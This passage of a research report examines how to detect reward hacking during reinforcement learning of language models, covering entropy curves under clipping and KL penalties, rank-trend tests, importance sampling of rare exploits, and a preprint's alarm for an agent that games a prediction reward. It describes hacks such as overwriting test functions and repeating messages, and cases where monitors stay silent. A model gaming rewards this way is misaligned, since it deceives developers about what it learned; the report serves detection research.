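The training recipe can change the entropy curve as much as the task does. Many recipes use clipping, which limits how far the model can move on one batch of answers. GRPO often makes several updates from the same batch, comparing each sampled token's current probability with its probability when the batch was drawn. With the usual bounds of 0.2, it stops pushing up a token from an above-average answer once the token is 20 percent more likely, and stops pushing down a token from a below-average answer once it is 20 percent less likely.

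The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 90 percent cannot become 20 percent likelier, because that would take it above 100 percent, but a token at 1 percent reaches the limit at 1.2 percent. Upper clipping therefore limits the growth of rare rewarded tokens, and that growth would have raised entropy. *CE-GPPO* (2025) likewise found that the clipped updates would have slowed the decline in entropy. Lower clipping has the opposite effect on entropy, because it stops training from further suppressing tokens whose probability has already fallen.

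Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that both effects hold with high probability in a simplified model when one token is much more likely than the rest. This condition is common in language models. Their three-billion-parameter model gave a single token at least 90 percent probability at 78 percent of positions before training and 92 percent after 360 steps. The proof doesn't cover evenly balanced decisions, such as a choice among four equally likely tools.

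To isolate the effect of clipping, Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards. These rewards favour no option on average, so the covariance term in the simple model is zero. With both clipping bounds at 0.2, token entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. It stayed roughly constant in a model with freshly initialised weights, whose choices were close to uniform. A fall in token entropy therefore doesn't show that the model is learning to earn more reward.

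They also checked the effect with a standard optimiser and real rewards. Starting from identical copies of a model, they made one update with each combination of the two clips on or off. Turning on the upper clip lowered entropy, turning on the lower one raised it, and the upper clip's effect was two to three times as large. This tests the mechanism more cleanly than a comparison of whole training runs, though it covers only one update.

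Removing the upper clip raised entropy when the rewards were random, but entropy still fell when the rewards were real, as the covariance rule would predict if the model's preferred answers tended to be correct. The starting policy also matters. In a two-option simulation with uninformative rewards and no clipping, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that entropy grew only when one option started out much more likely than the other.

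Small changes to the bounds can reverse the trend. *Learning on the Job* (2025) reports that entropy fell steadily with an upper bound of 0.2 but began to rise with 0.28. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that entropy rose throughout training with a lower bound of 0.1 and dropped rapidly towards zero with 0.2 or more. With a large upper bound, entropy fell early and rebounded later, so a baseline from the early steps would have been misleading for the rest of the run.

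Taricco's general statement that a larger clipping range can speed up entropy collapse fits these results for the lower bound, but raising the upper bound alone tends to preserve entropy.

The upper bound may also affect how fast a hack spreads. Suppose a hack depends on one token whose probability starts at 1 percent, and that clipping strictly limits its growth on each batch. The token would need at least 14 batches to pass 11 percent with a bound of 0.2, but only 10 with a bound of 0.28. This example is simplified, because updates from other tokens can also make the hack more likely. Still, it suggests that a training recipe chosen to preserve exploration could shorten the time available for a warning.

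### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Some recipes reward entropy directly. In the simple model, an entropy bonus with strength α adds a term to the equation:

dH/dt = −Cov(ln *p*, *r*) + α Var(ln *p*)

The variance is never negative, so the bonus always pushes entropy up, and it pushes harder when some options are much likelier than others. Entropy stops falling when the two terms balance. A hack can then have most of the probability while some of the other options keep a share, and the final entropy depends partly on α.

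The strength is difficult to choose for language models. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on token entropy, 0.005 held it steady, and 0.01 made it explode. Some methods adjust the strength automatically. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes one that is meant to keep token entropy above a chosen floor, which in that study was 0.3657, the model's entropy before training. If the method works, an alarm set below the floor can't go off, whatever the model learns. Choice entropy could still collapse, because it can move separately from token entropy.

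A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before training. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the penalty has almost no effect at first, when the two policies are the same, and grows as they separate. In the simple model, training with a penalty of strength β converges to a policy in which each option's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(*r*/β).

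A KL penalty can stop a hack partway. With one honest method and a hack that starts at 1 percent of answers, the hack settles at 50 percent if its reward advantage is 4.6 times β. Two-option entropy has then risen to its maximum of 1 bit, so an alarm for falling entropy would never go off, even though half the answers are hacks. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, a KL penalty kept token entropy stable but made the models perform worse.

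Changing the training algorithm can have similar effects. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why GRPO tends to lose entropy while DAPO, a variant with a higher upper clipping bound, tends to preserve it. In *SCOPE-RL* (2025), token entropy fell from 0.2368 to 0.0395 under ordinary GRPO. It ended at 0.5028 and 0.5795 in two runs that used the paper's entropy-control method with different clipping bounds.

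A final entropy of 0.04 would therefore be normal for one of these recipes and far from normal for the other. A team needs comparison runs without reward hacking that use the same algorithm, clipping bounds, entropy bonus and KL penalty as the run it is monitoring. If it changes one of these settings partway through, it should measure a new baseline, because the change can alter the entropy curve even if what the model is rewarded for stays the same.

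## How does a rank-trend monitor work, and what does it add?

The "rank trend" in a rank-trend monitor is usually a rank correlation between the training step and the named behaviour's frequency. It could also mean the behaviour's climb in a list of all behaviours ordered by frequency, for example from fortieth place to third. A place in that list is hard to interpret because it depends on the other behaviours listed. If many rare behaviours are about equally common, a hack can gain twenty places by growing from 1 to 2 percent. A hack already in first place can't climb further, even if it grows from 40 to 90 percent. The correlation avoids these problems because it uses only the behaviour's own frequency over time.

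### Scoring a trend

Suppose a team saves eight checkpoints of the model in the running example, samples answers from each, and counts the answers that overwrite the test function.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate | 1% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 4% | 9% | 20% | 45% |
| Rank of the rate | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The hack rate almost always rises, but not in a straight line. The Pearson correlation between checkpoint and hack rate, which measures how closely the points fit a line, is therefore only 0.80.

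Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of raw values. It is 1 if the rate always rises and −1 if it always falls. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, it is also less sensitive to outliers. When no two rates are equal, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of checkpoints and *d* is the difference between a checkpoint's position and the rank of its rate. Here four checkpoints are one place out of order, so Σ *d*² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/504 = 0.95.

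Kendall's tau compares every pair of checkpoints, and eight checkpoints make 28 pairs. The rate rises from the earlier checkpoint to the later one in 26 pairs and falls in the other two (from 3 percent to 2, and from 5 to 4). The score S is the number of rises minus the number of falls, so S = 26 - 2 = 24. Tau is S divided by the number of pairs, or 24/28 = 0.86.

The Mann–Kendall test checks whether S is larger than chance would explain. If the rates came in random order, S would average zero, with variance *n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5)/18. For eight checkpoints this is 65.3, which gives a standard deviation of 8.08. For a positive S, the test statistic is

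Z = (S − 1)/√Var(S) = 23/8.08 = 2.85

Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth normal curve to approximate S, which takes only whole values. Z for this series is well above 1.645, the threshold for detecting a rise at the 5 percent level.

PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from a US national laboratory, recommends using exact probabilities instead of Z for ten or fewer observations. Eight different values can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and only 35 of those give an S of 24 or more, so the exact probability is 0.0009. The normal approximation gives about 0.002.

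All three statistics would be the same whether the last rate was 21 percent or 100 percent, so a high tau doesn't show how common the hack is. The team should also log the rate.

### How early it can respond

The table shows the result the test would have given as each checkpoint arrived. The last column gives the probability of an S at least as large as the one observed if the order were random.

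| Checkpoints so far | Latest hack rate | S | Tau | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4% | 6 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 9% | 11 | 0.73 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 20% | 17 | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 45% | 24 | 0.86 | 0.0009 |

In the first five checkpoints, the later hack rate is higher in eight of the ten pairs, which suggests a rise even though no rate is above 5 percent. But randomly ordered rates would show at least as strong a rise about one time in eight. The trend first becomes significant at the 5 percent level at the sixth checkpoint, when 9 percent of answers are hacks. Testing at every checkpoint also makes a false alarm more likely.

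A simpler rule, raising an alarm when the hack rate reaches 5 percent, would have gone off at the fourth checkpoint, two checkpoints earlier. A frequency limit like this may work better than a trend test if the behaviour is plainly a hack and the team can count it directly. The trend test is more useful for behaviours that also have innocent uses. For example, a model might write its own tests in 10 percent of answers for good reasons, and a team that doesn't know the normal rate can still look for a steady rise.

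The test can detect small rises if each checkpoint has enough answers. Suppose the rate grows from 1.0 to 1.7 percent in equal steps over eight checkpoints. With 256 answers per checkpoint, the sampling error in each rate is at least 0.6 percentage points, almost as large as the whole rise, so the test would usually miss it. With 10,000 answers, the error is about 0.1 points, and the test would almost always detect the rise.

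Before a hack first appears, its measured rate is zero at every checkpoint. Suppose the rates are 0 percent at five checkpoints and then 1, 2 and 5 percent. Pairs of equal values add nothing to S, so S is 18. PNNL's formula for ties lowers the variance to 48.7, which makes Z 2.44. The exact probability is 1 in 336, because only one of the 336 distinct orders of these values gives an S that high.

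A long flat period makes a late rise harder to detect. If a rate varies randomly over 40 checkpoints and then rises above all its earlier values for three in a row, Z averages only about 1.3. Using only the last eight checkpoints raises that average to about 2.1. A shorter history makes sudden hacks easier to detect but leaves less data for finding slow ones. PNNL gives four observations as the minimum. With four, only an unbroken rise passes at the 5 percent level, since a random order produces one with probability 1/24.

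### The behaviour has to have a name

Unlike entropy, a trend test shows which behaviour is growing, but only if someone thought to track it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a habit that would have been easy to count, though few people would have thought to look for it. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The habit "crept in subtly", without the spike in a training metric that some bugs cause.

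According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 66.7 percent of them but only 2.5 percent of responses. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses. Counting the word in Nerdy responses alone would have shown the habit much more clearly than an overall count, but only if someone was already tracking that word.

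One way around the naming problem is to track a very large number of features and look for the ones that trend. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for a model they trained with GRPO to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate by message. They ran the game transcripts through a separate language model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into features, which often match recognisable concepts. They then computed correlations, including Spearman's, between each feature and the training step.

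One of the features Yan and colleagues found tracked duplicate messages. The reward included 0.02 points per message in some phases of the game, so the agent could earn more by repeating a message. The agent also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both patterns. This is direct evidence that rank correlation can help find a reward hack, but Yan and colleagues studied finished runs and left live monitoring to future work.

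It also shows that trends are common, since about 60 percent of all features correlated positively with the training step. Many of the trends examined were changes in style or strategy, such as adopting the persona of Napoleon or asking questions to gather intelligence. The main analysis used 900 games, but they came from only 25 steps of a single run, so a second run might have produced different trends.

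In the same project, the warning sign was the lack of a trend in one behaviour. One run improved and another stalled, but their rewards looked the same until step 9. From step 6, a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game began to change in the successful run but stayed flat in the other. This gave three steps of warning that the second run was failing to learn a needed skill, but the researchers needed the successful run for comparison to recognise it.

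*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides more examples of harmless trends. It correlated features with the training reward instead of the training step and kept those with a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. The features that grew with reward were mostly formatting, such as paragraph breaks (0.93) and markers between reasoning steps (0.84 and 0.92). A rank-trend monitor that covered every feature would report these alongside any hack, and slow, legitimate learning would trigger more alarms. An alarm is therefore a reason to read some answers, and it is strong evidence of hacking only if the flagged behaviour has few innocent explanations.

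### Successive checkpoints are not independent

The probabilities above assume that checkpoints are independent, but each one starts from the weights of the one before. If chance makes the hack slightly more likely at one step, later checkpoints inherit the change, so high readings tend to follow high readings. This is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a delayed copy of itself. If the team draws fresh answers at each checkpoint, sampling error doesn't add much to it, but the policy's drift still carries over.

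Positive autocorrelation makes S vary more than the Mann–Kendall formula assumes, because a few lucky steps can keep the rate high for a long time. The test then detects a trend too often in series that have none. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, proved that the ordinary test does not control false positives for such series, even with large samples.

They also simulated series in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the previous value plus random noise. None of the series had a trend, so a test at the 5 percent level should have found one in about 5 percent of them. When the fraction was 0.6, the ordinary test found a trend in 18 to 21 percent. The rate was no better with 1,000 observations than with 10. Even at 0.2, the test gave false positives in 8 to 10 percent of the series.

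Their variance formula explains the size of the error. At 0.6, the variance of S in a long series is about 3.9 times what the ordinary test assumes, so the standard deviation is almost twice as large. The cut-off of 1.645 is then only 0.83 actual standard deviations above zero, which the test statistic exceeds by chance about 20 percent of the time.

Romano and Tirlea address this with a studentised permutation test. A permutation test shuffles the observations many times, computes the statistic for each shuffle, and checks how unusual the original statistic is by comparison. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, so the shuffled statistics vary less than they should. Studentising corrects for this by dividing each statistic by an estimate of its own standard deviation. The estimate includes the correlation between nearby observations, so it grows when the series is autocorrelated, and dividing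 by it puts the original and shuffled statistics on the same scale.

At 0.6, this test gave false positives in 3.5 to 6.8 percent of the simulated series, close to the intended 5 percent. It was less reliable in some other settings. At a fraction of −0.6, where high values tended to follow low ones, it gave false positives in 19 percent of series with 50 observations, though training runs seem less likely to behave this way.

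The guarantee for autocorrelated data applies only to long series, and eight checkpoints are far too few to estimate autocorrelation well. The guarantee also requires the series to be stationary when there is no trend, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. A hack rate that drifts by accumulating random changes isn't stationary, because it has no fixed level to return to. Either test could therefore detect a trend when there is only drift. Hacking would have increased, but the alarm would give little reason to expect the increase to continue.

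Other remedies are simpler. The documentation for mannkendall, a software package, describes removing the autocorrelation before the test (prewhitening) or increasing the variance to reflect the number of independent measurements. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall’s τ*, recommend a version of the second approach, which multiplies the variance by

1 + 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) × Σ (*n* − *i*)(*n* − *i* − 1)(*n* − *i* − 2) ρ(*i*)

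Here ρ(*i*) is the autocorrelation of the ranks between observations *i* steps apart. If it were 0.6 for adjacent checkpoints in the running example, 0.36 for checkpoints two apart, and so on, the variance would be 2.1 times as large and Z would fall from 2.85 to 1.96. The trend would still be significant at the 5 percent level, but the evidence for it would be much weaker. Teams should remove any trend from their data before estimating the autocorrelation, since a steady rise alone makes neighbouring values similar.

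Smoothing can make the problem worse. If a monitor averages the hack rate over a moving window, neighbouring readings share some of the same answers. In Chen and colleagues' simulated series of 1,200 samples with a window of 120, the ordinary test's formula underestimated how much tau varied when the window moved by 10 or 20 samples at a time, but worked well when it moved by 50 or 100. Using separate batches of answers avoids this extra autocorrelation, but means waiting longer for each reading.

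### Estimating a hack that is too rare to count

A trend test can't detect a hack that never appears in the sample. If one answer in 100,000 is a hack, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such low rates with importance sampling, which makes a rare event common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for that change.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on programming problems whose checkers had deliberate flaws, training on some types of exploit and holding out others for testing. They also trained a second copy, the donor, on exploitative solutions without any reasoning. When the donor did generate reasoning, it often led towards an exploit. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the main model, let it finish the answer, and checked whether the result was an exploit.

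Each exploit's weight is then the main model's probability of producing that opening without help, divided by the donor's probability of producing it. Suppose the donor produces an opening with probability 0.1 and the main model with probability 0.00001. The weight is 0.00001/0.1, or one in 10,000. If half of the answers with this opening are exploits, each appearance of the opening adds an average of 0.00005 to the estimate.

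The estimates were far too low early in training. At checkpoint 1, importance sampling gave an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. At checkpoint 15, the estimate was still about 90,000 times too low. The method is correct on average, but the average can depend on rare openings with very large weights, which a limited sample usually misses. The donor's openings also differed from the way most early exploits began. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent of the exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning, which suggests that the model often stumbled on them while trying to solve the problem. By checkpoint 44, this share had dropped to 16.7 percent. Later estimates were closer to the measured rates, but some were above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

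The trend was more informative than the level. EleutherAI used the trend over the first few checkpoints to predict whether the rate for each type of exploit would ever pass 10 percent. The score was the slope of a regression against the logarithm of the checkpoint number, not a rank statistic. Six of the 16 cases passed 10 percent. At the earlier of two cut-offs, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90, meaning that a case that passed 10 percent had a higher slope than one that didn't in about 54 of the 60 possible pairs. At the later cut-off, the AUC was 1.00, compared with 0.82 using openings from a donor in a different model family and 0.52, about as good as guessing, using openings written by Claude.

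A rank test might suit these estimates because their errors were so uneven, though EleutherAI didn't test this. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the overall estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 even though the true rate rose. A rank test would count this drop as only one reversed pair among the first five checkpoints.

The researchers call the prediction task unrealistically easy. Most of the cases that stayed below 10 percent came from models trained on unrelated data, and only two came from the exploit-trained model, so the score mainly reflects how well the method distinguished a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, which copies worked examples, so it doesn't show whether the trend would predict hacks that a model discovers through reinforcement learning. Like any trend test, the method can also miss an exploit that nobody has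 thought to look for.

### Trends as signs of a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists also use rank trends to look for signs that a system is close to an abrupt change. As a system approaches such a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. This raises their variance and autocorrelation. Researchers measure both in a moving window and use Kendall's tau to test whether they are rising. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, tau is the most common choice because it tolerates outliers and curved trends, although it can miss a change in how fast a trend is rising.

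These indicators need a lot of data. Chen and colleagues simulated an ecosystem approaching collapse, where tau should be positive. It leaned positive with 2,000 or more observations, but with 200 or fewer, its values were almost symmetric around zero, as they would be for random noise. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* reports that indicators failed in a real experiment, often falling over time when the researchers used thirty-day windows.

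The idea is also hard to apply to hack rates because the variance of a measured rate depends on the rate itself. With 256 answers per checkpoint, sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points when the true rate is 1 percent and 1.9 points when it is 10 percent. Rising variance may therefore mean only that the hack is becoming more common, which the team could see directly from the counts.

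*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025), an unreviewed personal report, claims that autocorrelation can predict hacking in reinforcement learning. The alarm goes off when the autocorrelation of the detrended hacking rate exceeds 0.7, which is a fixed threshold and not a test for a rising trend. Chauhan reports no false alarms and between 700 and 2,800 steps of warning. However, when the reward depended only on the final answer, as it does in the LeetCode example, the alarm caught only a third of the cases. In that part of the report, the only run Chauhan identifies as real training lasted 50 steps, while the hacking supposedly began between steps 1,100 and 8,000, so it is unclear whether the longer runs were real or simulated.

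## What happened when an entropy-based early warning was tested?

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a July 2026 preprint by independent researcher Yu Wang, comes closest to a direct test. Wang's alarm combined falling entropy with two other signs, and it went off before each of the three collapses used to test it. Entropy alone would have raised false alarms in three other runs, including one whose success rate was about to double.

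### Rewarding an agent for its predictions

Most of the experiments use ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. The agent earns 10 points for completing its task within 50 moves, gets nothing for failing, and loses 0.1 points for each invalid command. A new agent rarely succeeds, so this reward gives it little to learn from. A common remedy is to add a smaller reward that the agent can earn at every move.

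Wang rewarded the agent for predicting what it would see next. At each move, the model wrote down its expected location, whether any objects would be visible, and the state of any container. A program compared this with the game's next message and gave the prediction a score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for move *t* was the change in that score, multiplied by a small coefficient λ:

*r*ₜ = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

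When we add up these rewards over a game, the scores in the middle cancel, leaving only λ times the difference between the last score and the first. With λ at 0.1, predictions can change the total by at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for completing the task, which looks too small to distract the agent.

Yet every run that kept this reward under GRPO's usual scoring collapsed, in both ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Wang counts eleven such runs. The table shows the standard ALFWorld run for each size of Qwen3 model.

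| Parameters | Peak success before the decline | Decline begins | No successes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | No clear peak | Steps 15–20 | Step 30 |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | Step 45 | Step 85 |
| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | Step 48 | Step 65 |

All three agents ended up predicting perfectly, using all 50 moves and never completing a task. The preprint's title refers to an old puzzle: if minds try to avoid surprise, as some theories claim, why don't they sit in dark rooms, where nothing unexpected happens?

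### How the small reward took over

This happens because GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at the same task all fail, and their prediction rewards total 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.026, so the advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. The best failed attempt is reinforced nearly as strongly as a real success would be.

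Making the reward smaller doesn't help. If λ were ten times smaller, the differences between attempts would shrink tenfold, but so would the standard deviation. Let *s*ᵢ be attempt *i*'s total change in prediction score, and σ the standard deviation of those totals. When every attempt fails, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = λ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)/(λσ) = (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)/σ

and λ cancels. (This leaves out the penalty for invalid commands, which matters only if it varies about as much as the prediction reward or more.)

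If the first attempt had succeeded and also earned 10 points, the standard deviation would be about 5, and a difference of 0.02 between two failed attempts would change the advantage by only 0.004. The prediction reward therefore dominates in groups where every attempt fails, which are common early in training.

The effect was even stronger in Wang's software, which treats each move as a separate sample. The largest possible advantage among *n* samples is (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is 1.5 for four attempts but about 14 for the 200 moves those attempts can contain. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction in the all-fail groups, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Setting λ to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave peaks of 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed.

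The problem then reinforces itself. Familiar places are easier to predict, so training steers the agent towards them. The agent completes fewer tasks there, which produces more groups without a success, and those groups increase the prediction reward's influence. In the two runs where Wang logged the share of all-fail groups during training, it rose to 100 percent and stayed there. In healthy runs it fell to about 25 percent.

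Wang tested this explanation by removing one factor at a time. Without the division, the agent finished at 51.6 percent success, close to the 49.5 percent of an ordinary run with no prediction reward. Keeping the division but discarding the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, although success reached only 39.6 percent. The collapse didn't occur with PPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++, which don't divide by a group's standard deviation, but it did with GiGPO, which does. Most of these comparisons use one run each, but the gap between zero and 40 or 50 percent is much larger than the usual variation between seeds.

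Another experiment replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by the same amount. Success dropped to 23.4 percent but never got stuck at zero. The agent couldn't raise a random reward, so the full collapse seems to require a reward it can game. This result is the best reason to count the collapse as reward hacking.

### What the collapsed agent did

To see how behaviour had changed, Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and a healthy one of the same size for twelve games each.

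| | Healthy agent | Collapsed agent |
|---|---|---|
| State-visitation entropy | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Locations visited per game | 4.6 | 1.25 |
| Share of moves that repeat the previous action | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Share of commands that are invalid | 0.173 | 0.005 |

The collapsed agent stayed in one or two places and repeated itself, but it issued far fewer invalid commands, so a team that tracked formatting errors would have thought it was improving.

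These figures are clear evidence of distributional collapse, but not of early warning. They compare two different agents after training, so they don't show whether the range of places or actions narrowed before success began to fall. An agent that repeats its last action 93 percent of the time would probably also have low choice entropy over its commands, but the preprint gives no curve for it.

### The alarm and its results

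The alarm goes off once a run has met three conditions:

- entropy has declined;
- prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95;
- the average game has lasted at least 95 percent of the maximum, or 47.5 of the 50 moves.

The entropy in this rule appears to be token entropy. The rule doesn't require all three conditions to hold at the same step, because they tend to occur one after another.

Wang set the thresholds using the three collapsed runs in the first table and a fourth in which λ fell slowly to zero. Wang then froze the rule and scored it once, on a fixed date, against the fourteen other runs on the evaluation list. Three of these had collapsed because of the prediction reward, and the alarm caught all three.

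| Collapsed run | Steps between alarm and collapse |
|---|---|
| Eight attempts per group instead of four | 73 |
| λ of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 53 |
| Sixteen attempts per group instead of four | 13 |

All three runs used the same game, 4-billion-parameter model, seed and added reward. They were not used to set the thresholds, but they closely resemble the runs that were.

Each lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the first evaluation at which success had fallen to 6.5 percent or less and never recovered. In the run with eight attempts per group, that evaluation was at step 130, so the alarm came at step 57. But success starts to fall well before that point. In the standard 4-billion-parameter run, 40 steps passed between the start of the decline and the first evaluation without a success. If the run with sixteen attempts per group followed a similar course, its 13-step warning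 came after success had started to fall.

The alarm's timing matters because Wang found no way to repair a collapsed agent. In the run where λ fell slowly to zero, the agent did not recover during the final 30 or so steps, when it received almost no prediction reward. Another collapsed run showed zero success in all eleven evaluations over the 50 steps after the division was switched off. Removing the prediction reward while success was still rising did work, and that run finished at 40.1 percent. An alarm that comes after the decline starts can still save computing time, but the team will probably have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

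Wang reports that the three signs appeared together 15 to 30 steps before the decline began. This range is hard to reconcile with the smallest model, which began to decline at steps 15 to 20, because the alarm would have needed to go off within the first five steps.

One of the eleven runs that stayed healthy during training set off the alarm. That run rewarded the model for its own stated confidence, and its success rate during training matched the baseline. In a larger evaluation of 140 games, it scored 38.6 percent, while three baseline runs averaged 44.1 percent. The alarm may have detected mild damage that the smaller evaluations missed, or it may have been false. Wang counts this as at most one false alarm in eleven runs.

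Wang had already learned from two of the eleven runs that entropy alone was unreliable, so they weren't a fresh test of the combined rule. Without them, there was one alarm in nine runs. Five more runs, including both WebShop runs, collapsed after the evaluation date, and Wang never scored the rule on them. The three-out-of-three result therefore covers only the runs Wang checked, which are too few to establish a detection rate.

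### How much did entropy contribute?

The preprint doesn't report how the rule performs without its entropy condition, and there are reasons to think its other two conditions account for much of its performance.

The agent was gaming prediction accuracy. A condition that accuracy must reach 0.95 is a fixed limit on a specific behaviour, and someone has to suspect that behaviour before setting the limit. An entropy monitor was supposed to have the advantage of working without anyone knowing which option is the hack.

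The accuracy condition also explains why the warning correctly stayed silent in many of the healthy runs. Accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.64 in the healthy run without the division, and between 0.6 and 0.8 in the run that discarded all-fail groups. It levelled off at 0.92 in a run that rewarded only improvements in prediction. The two ordinary baselines appear not to have made predictions. At least five of the eleven healthy runs would therefore have stayed below the accuracy limit regardless of their entropy.

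The length condition comes close to measuring the true objective. Successful games end early, so an average near 50 moves means few games succeeded. If successful games took 25 moves, an average of 47.5 would mean that only one game in ten succeeded. Monitoring length makes sense in ALFWorld, but the LeetCode hack has no equivalent measure, because a model that overwrites the tests gets the same result as one that solves the problem.

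### Three false alarms from entropy alone

Wang required all three signs because entropy also fell sharply in runs that didn't collapse, for at least three different reasons.

In the run that did not divide by the standard deviation, entropy dipped to 0.095 while the agent was winning. The agent had found actions that worked and was using them more consistently, as normally happens when an agent learns a task.

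Another run normalised the prediction reward separately and capped its influence. Entropy dipped to 0.094 while prediction accuracy was also falling, so the agent was not moving towards perfect prediction. The run finished at a poor 31.2 percent but never collapsed.

Entropy was most misleading in a run where Wang replaced the reward for correct predictions with a second training update, which taught the model to write the observation that actually came next. Entropy fell to 0.04, but the success rate then jumped from 28 to 59 percent between steps 65 and 72, and it later peaked at 87.5 percent.

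In a larger model trained with the same recipe, entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03 as success dropped to zero and stayed there. The smaller model's entropy had been almost as low, at 0.04, before its best stretch. It is hard to see how any threshold on entropy alone could have separated the two runs, though their entropies may not be exactly comparable because the models differ in size.

### Entropy recovered but the agent didn't

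After the prediction reward had destroyed an agent's performance, the agent's entropy rose again, but its success rate stayed at zero. Entropy settled at 0.39, 0.44 and 0.52 for the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the same order as before training.

A team that looked only at current entropy could therefore have mistaken a collapsed agent for a normal one. Wang's rule avoids this by checking whether entropy has declined at any point in the run. A monitor that starts late or compares each reading only with the last few steps would miss the earlier decline.

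The rebound also shows why the kind of entropy matters, since token entropy can recover when a model varies its wording, even if it keeps sending the same command. Wang concludes that the collapse is in the agent's behaviour, not in the randomness of its output. Entropy over the agent's commands might have stayed low after the collapse and given a more reliable reading, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

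### A collapse that the alarm couldn't catch

The recipe with the second training update had been safe in all ten completed ALFWorld runs with the 4-billion-parameter model. Wang then tried it on the 8-billion-parameter model with three seeds.

- With seed 0, success fell to zero at steps 15 to 20 and stayed there for the remaining 130 steps.
- With seed 42, three evaluations between steps 20 and 30 showed no successes, but the agent then recovered. It solved 85.0 percent of games in the final 140-game evaluation, compared with 45.0 percent for the baseline.
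- With seed 96, the agent was ahead of the other 8-billion-parameter runs at step 40, with 71.9 percent. Success then collapsed to zero at about step 85.

The seed that recovered gave the best result of any run trained on the true observations. Stopping training after three evaluations without a success would have discarded that run.

The alarm cannot catch these failures, because average game length never reached its limit in the run where Wang checked. The model's responses shrank instead, from 179 tokens per move to 36. Wang says this is outside the rule's scope because the run had no prediction reward. For the same reason, it probably isn't reward hacking. But a team monitoring a new run won't know which kind of failure to expect.

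Wang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on observations in shuffled order, which removes their connection to the game. The model did not collapse and reached 79.3 percent in the final evaluation. Halving the weight of the second update also prevented the permanent collapse with seed 0. Both results suggest that training on correct observations at full weight caused the collapse, but Wang treats this reading as tentative because the group has only six runs, one of which changed only the prompt.

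### How much weight can the study bear?

The study is unusually careful for a one-person project. Wang registered predictions before the runs finished and reported the ones that failed, such as the forecast that the 8-billion-parameter model would collapse last. The explanation for the collapse is based on simple algebra, and removing each contributing factor had the expected effect.

Much less evidence supports the alarm. All the relevant runs used Qwen3 models and one agent framework, mostly with a single seed and a quarter of the usual training budget. Evaluations during training covered only 32 games, so chance alone could move a success rate by almost nine percentage points. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the results.

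The hack is also unusual because the agent gave up 10 points for a successful game to earn at most 0.1 for perfect predictions. This happened only because GRPO scored failed attempts against one another. Since success was part of the training reward, the average reward would have fallen during the collapse, and anyone watching the reward curve could have seen it.

A team would most need another monitor when the reward curve looks healthy, as it does in the LeetCode example. Wang's study shows that an entropy-based alarm can come before a visible collapse, but it does not establish whether one can detect a hack that raises the reward without any visible sign of trouble in the curve.

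### Other alarms for collapse

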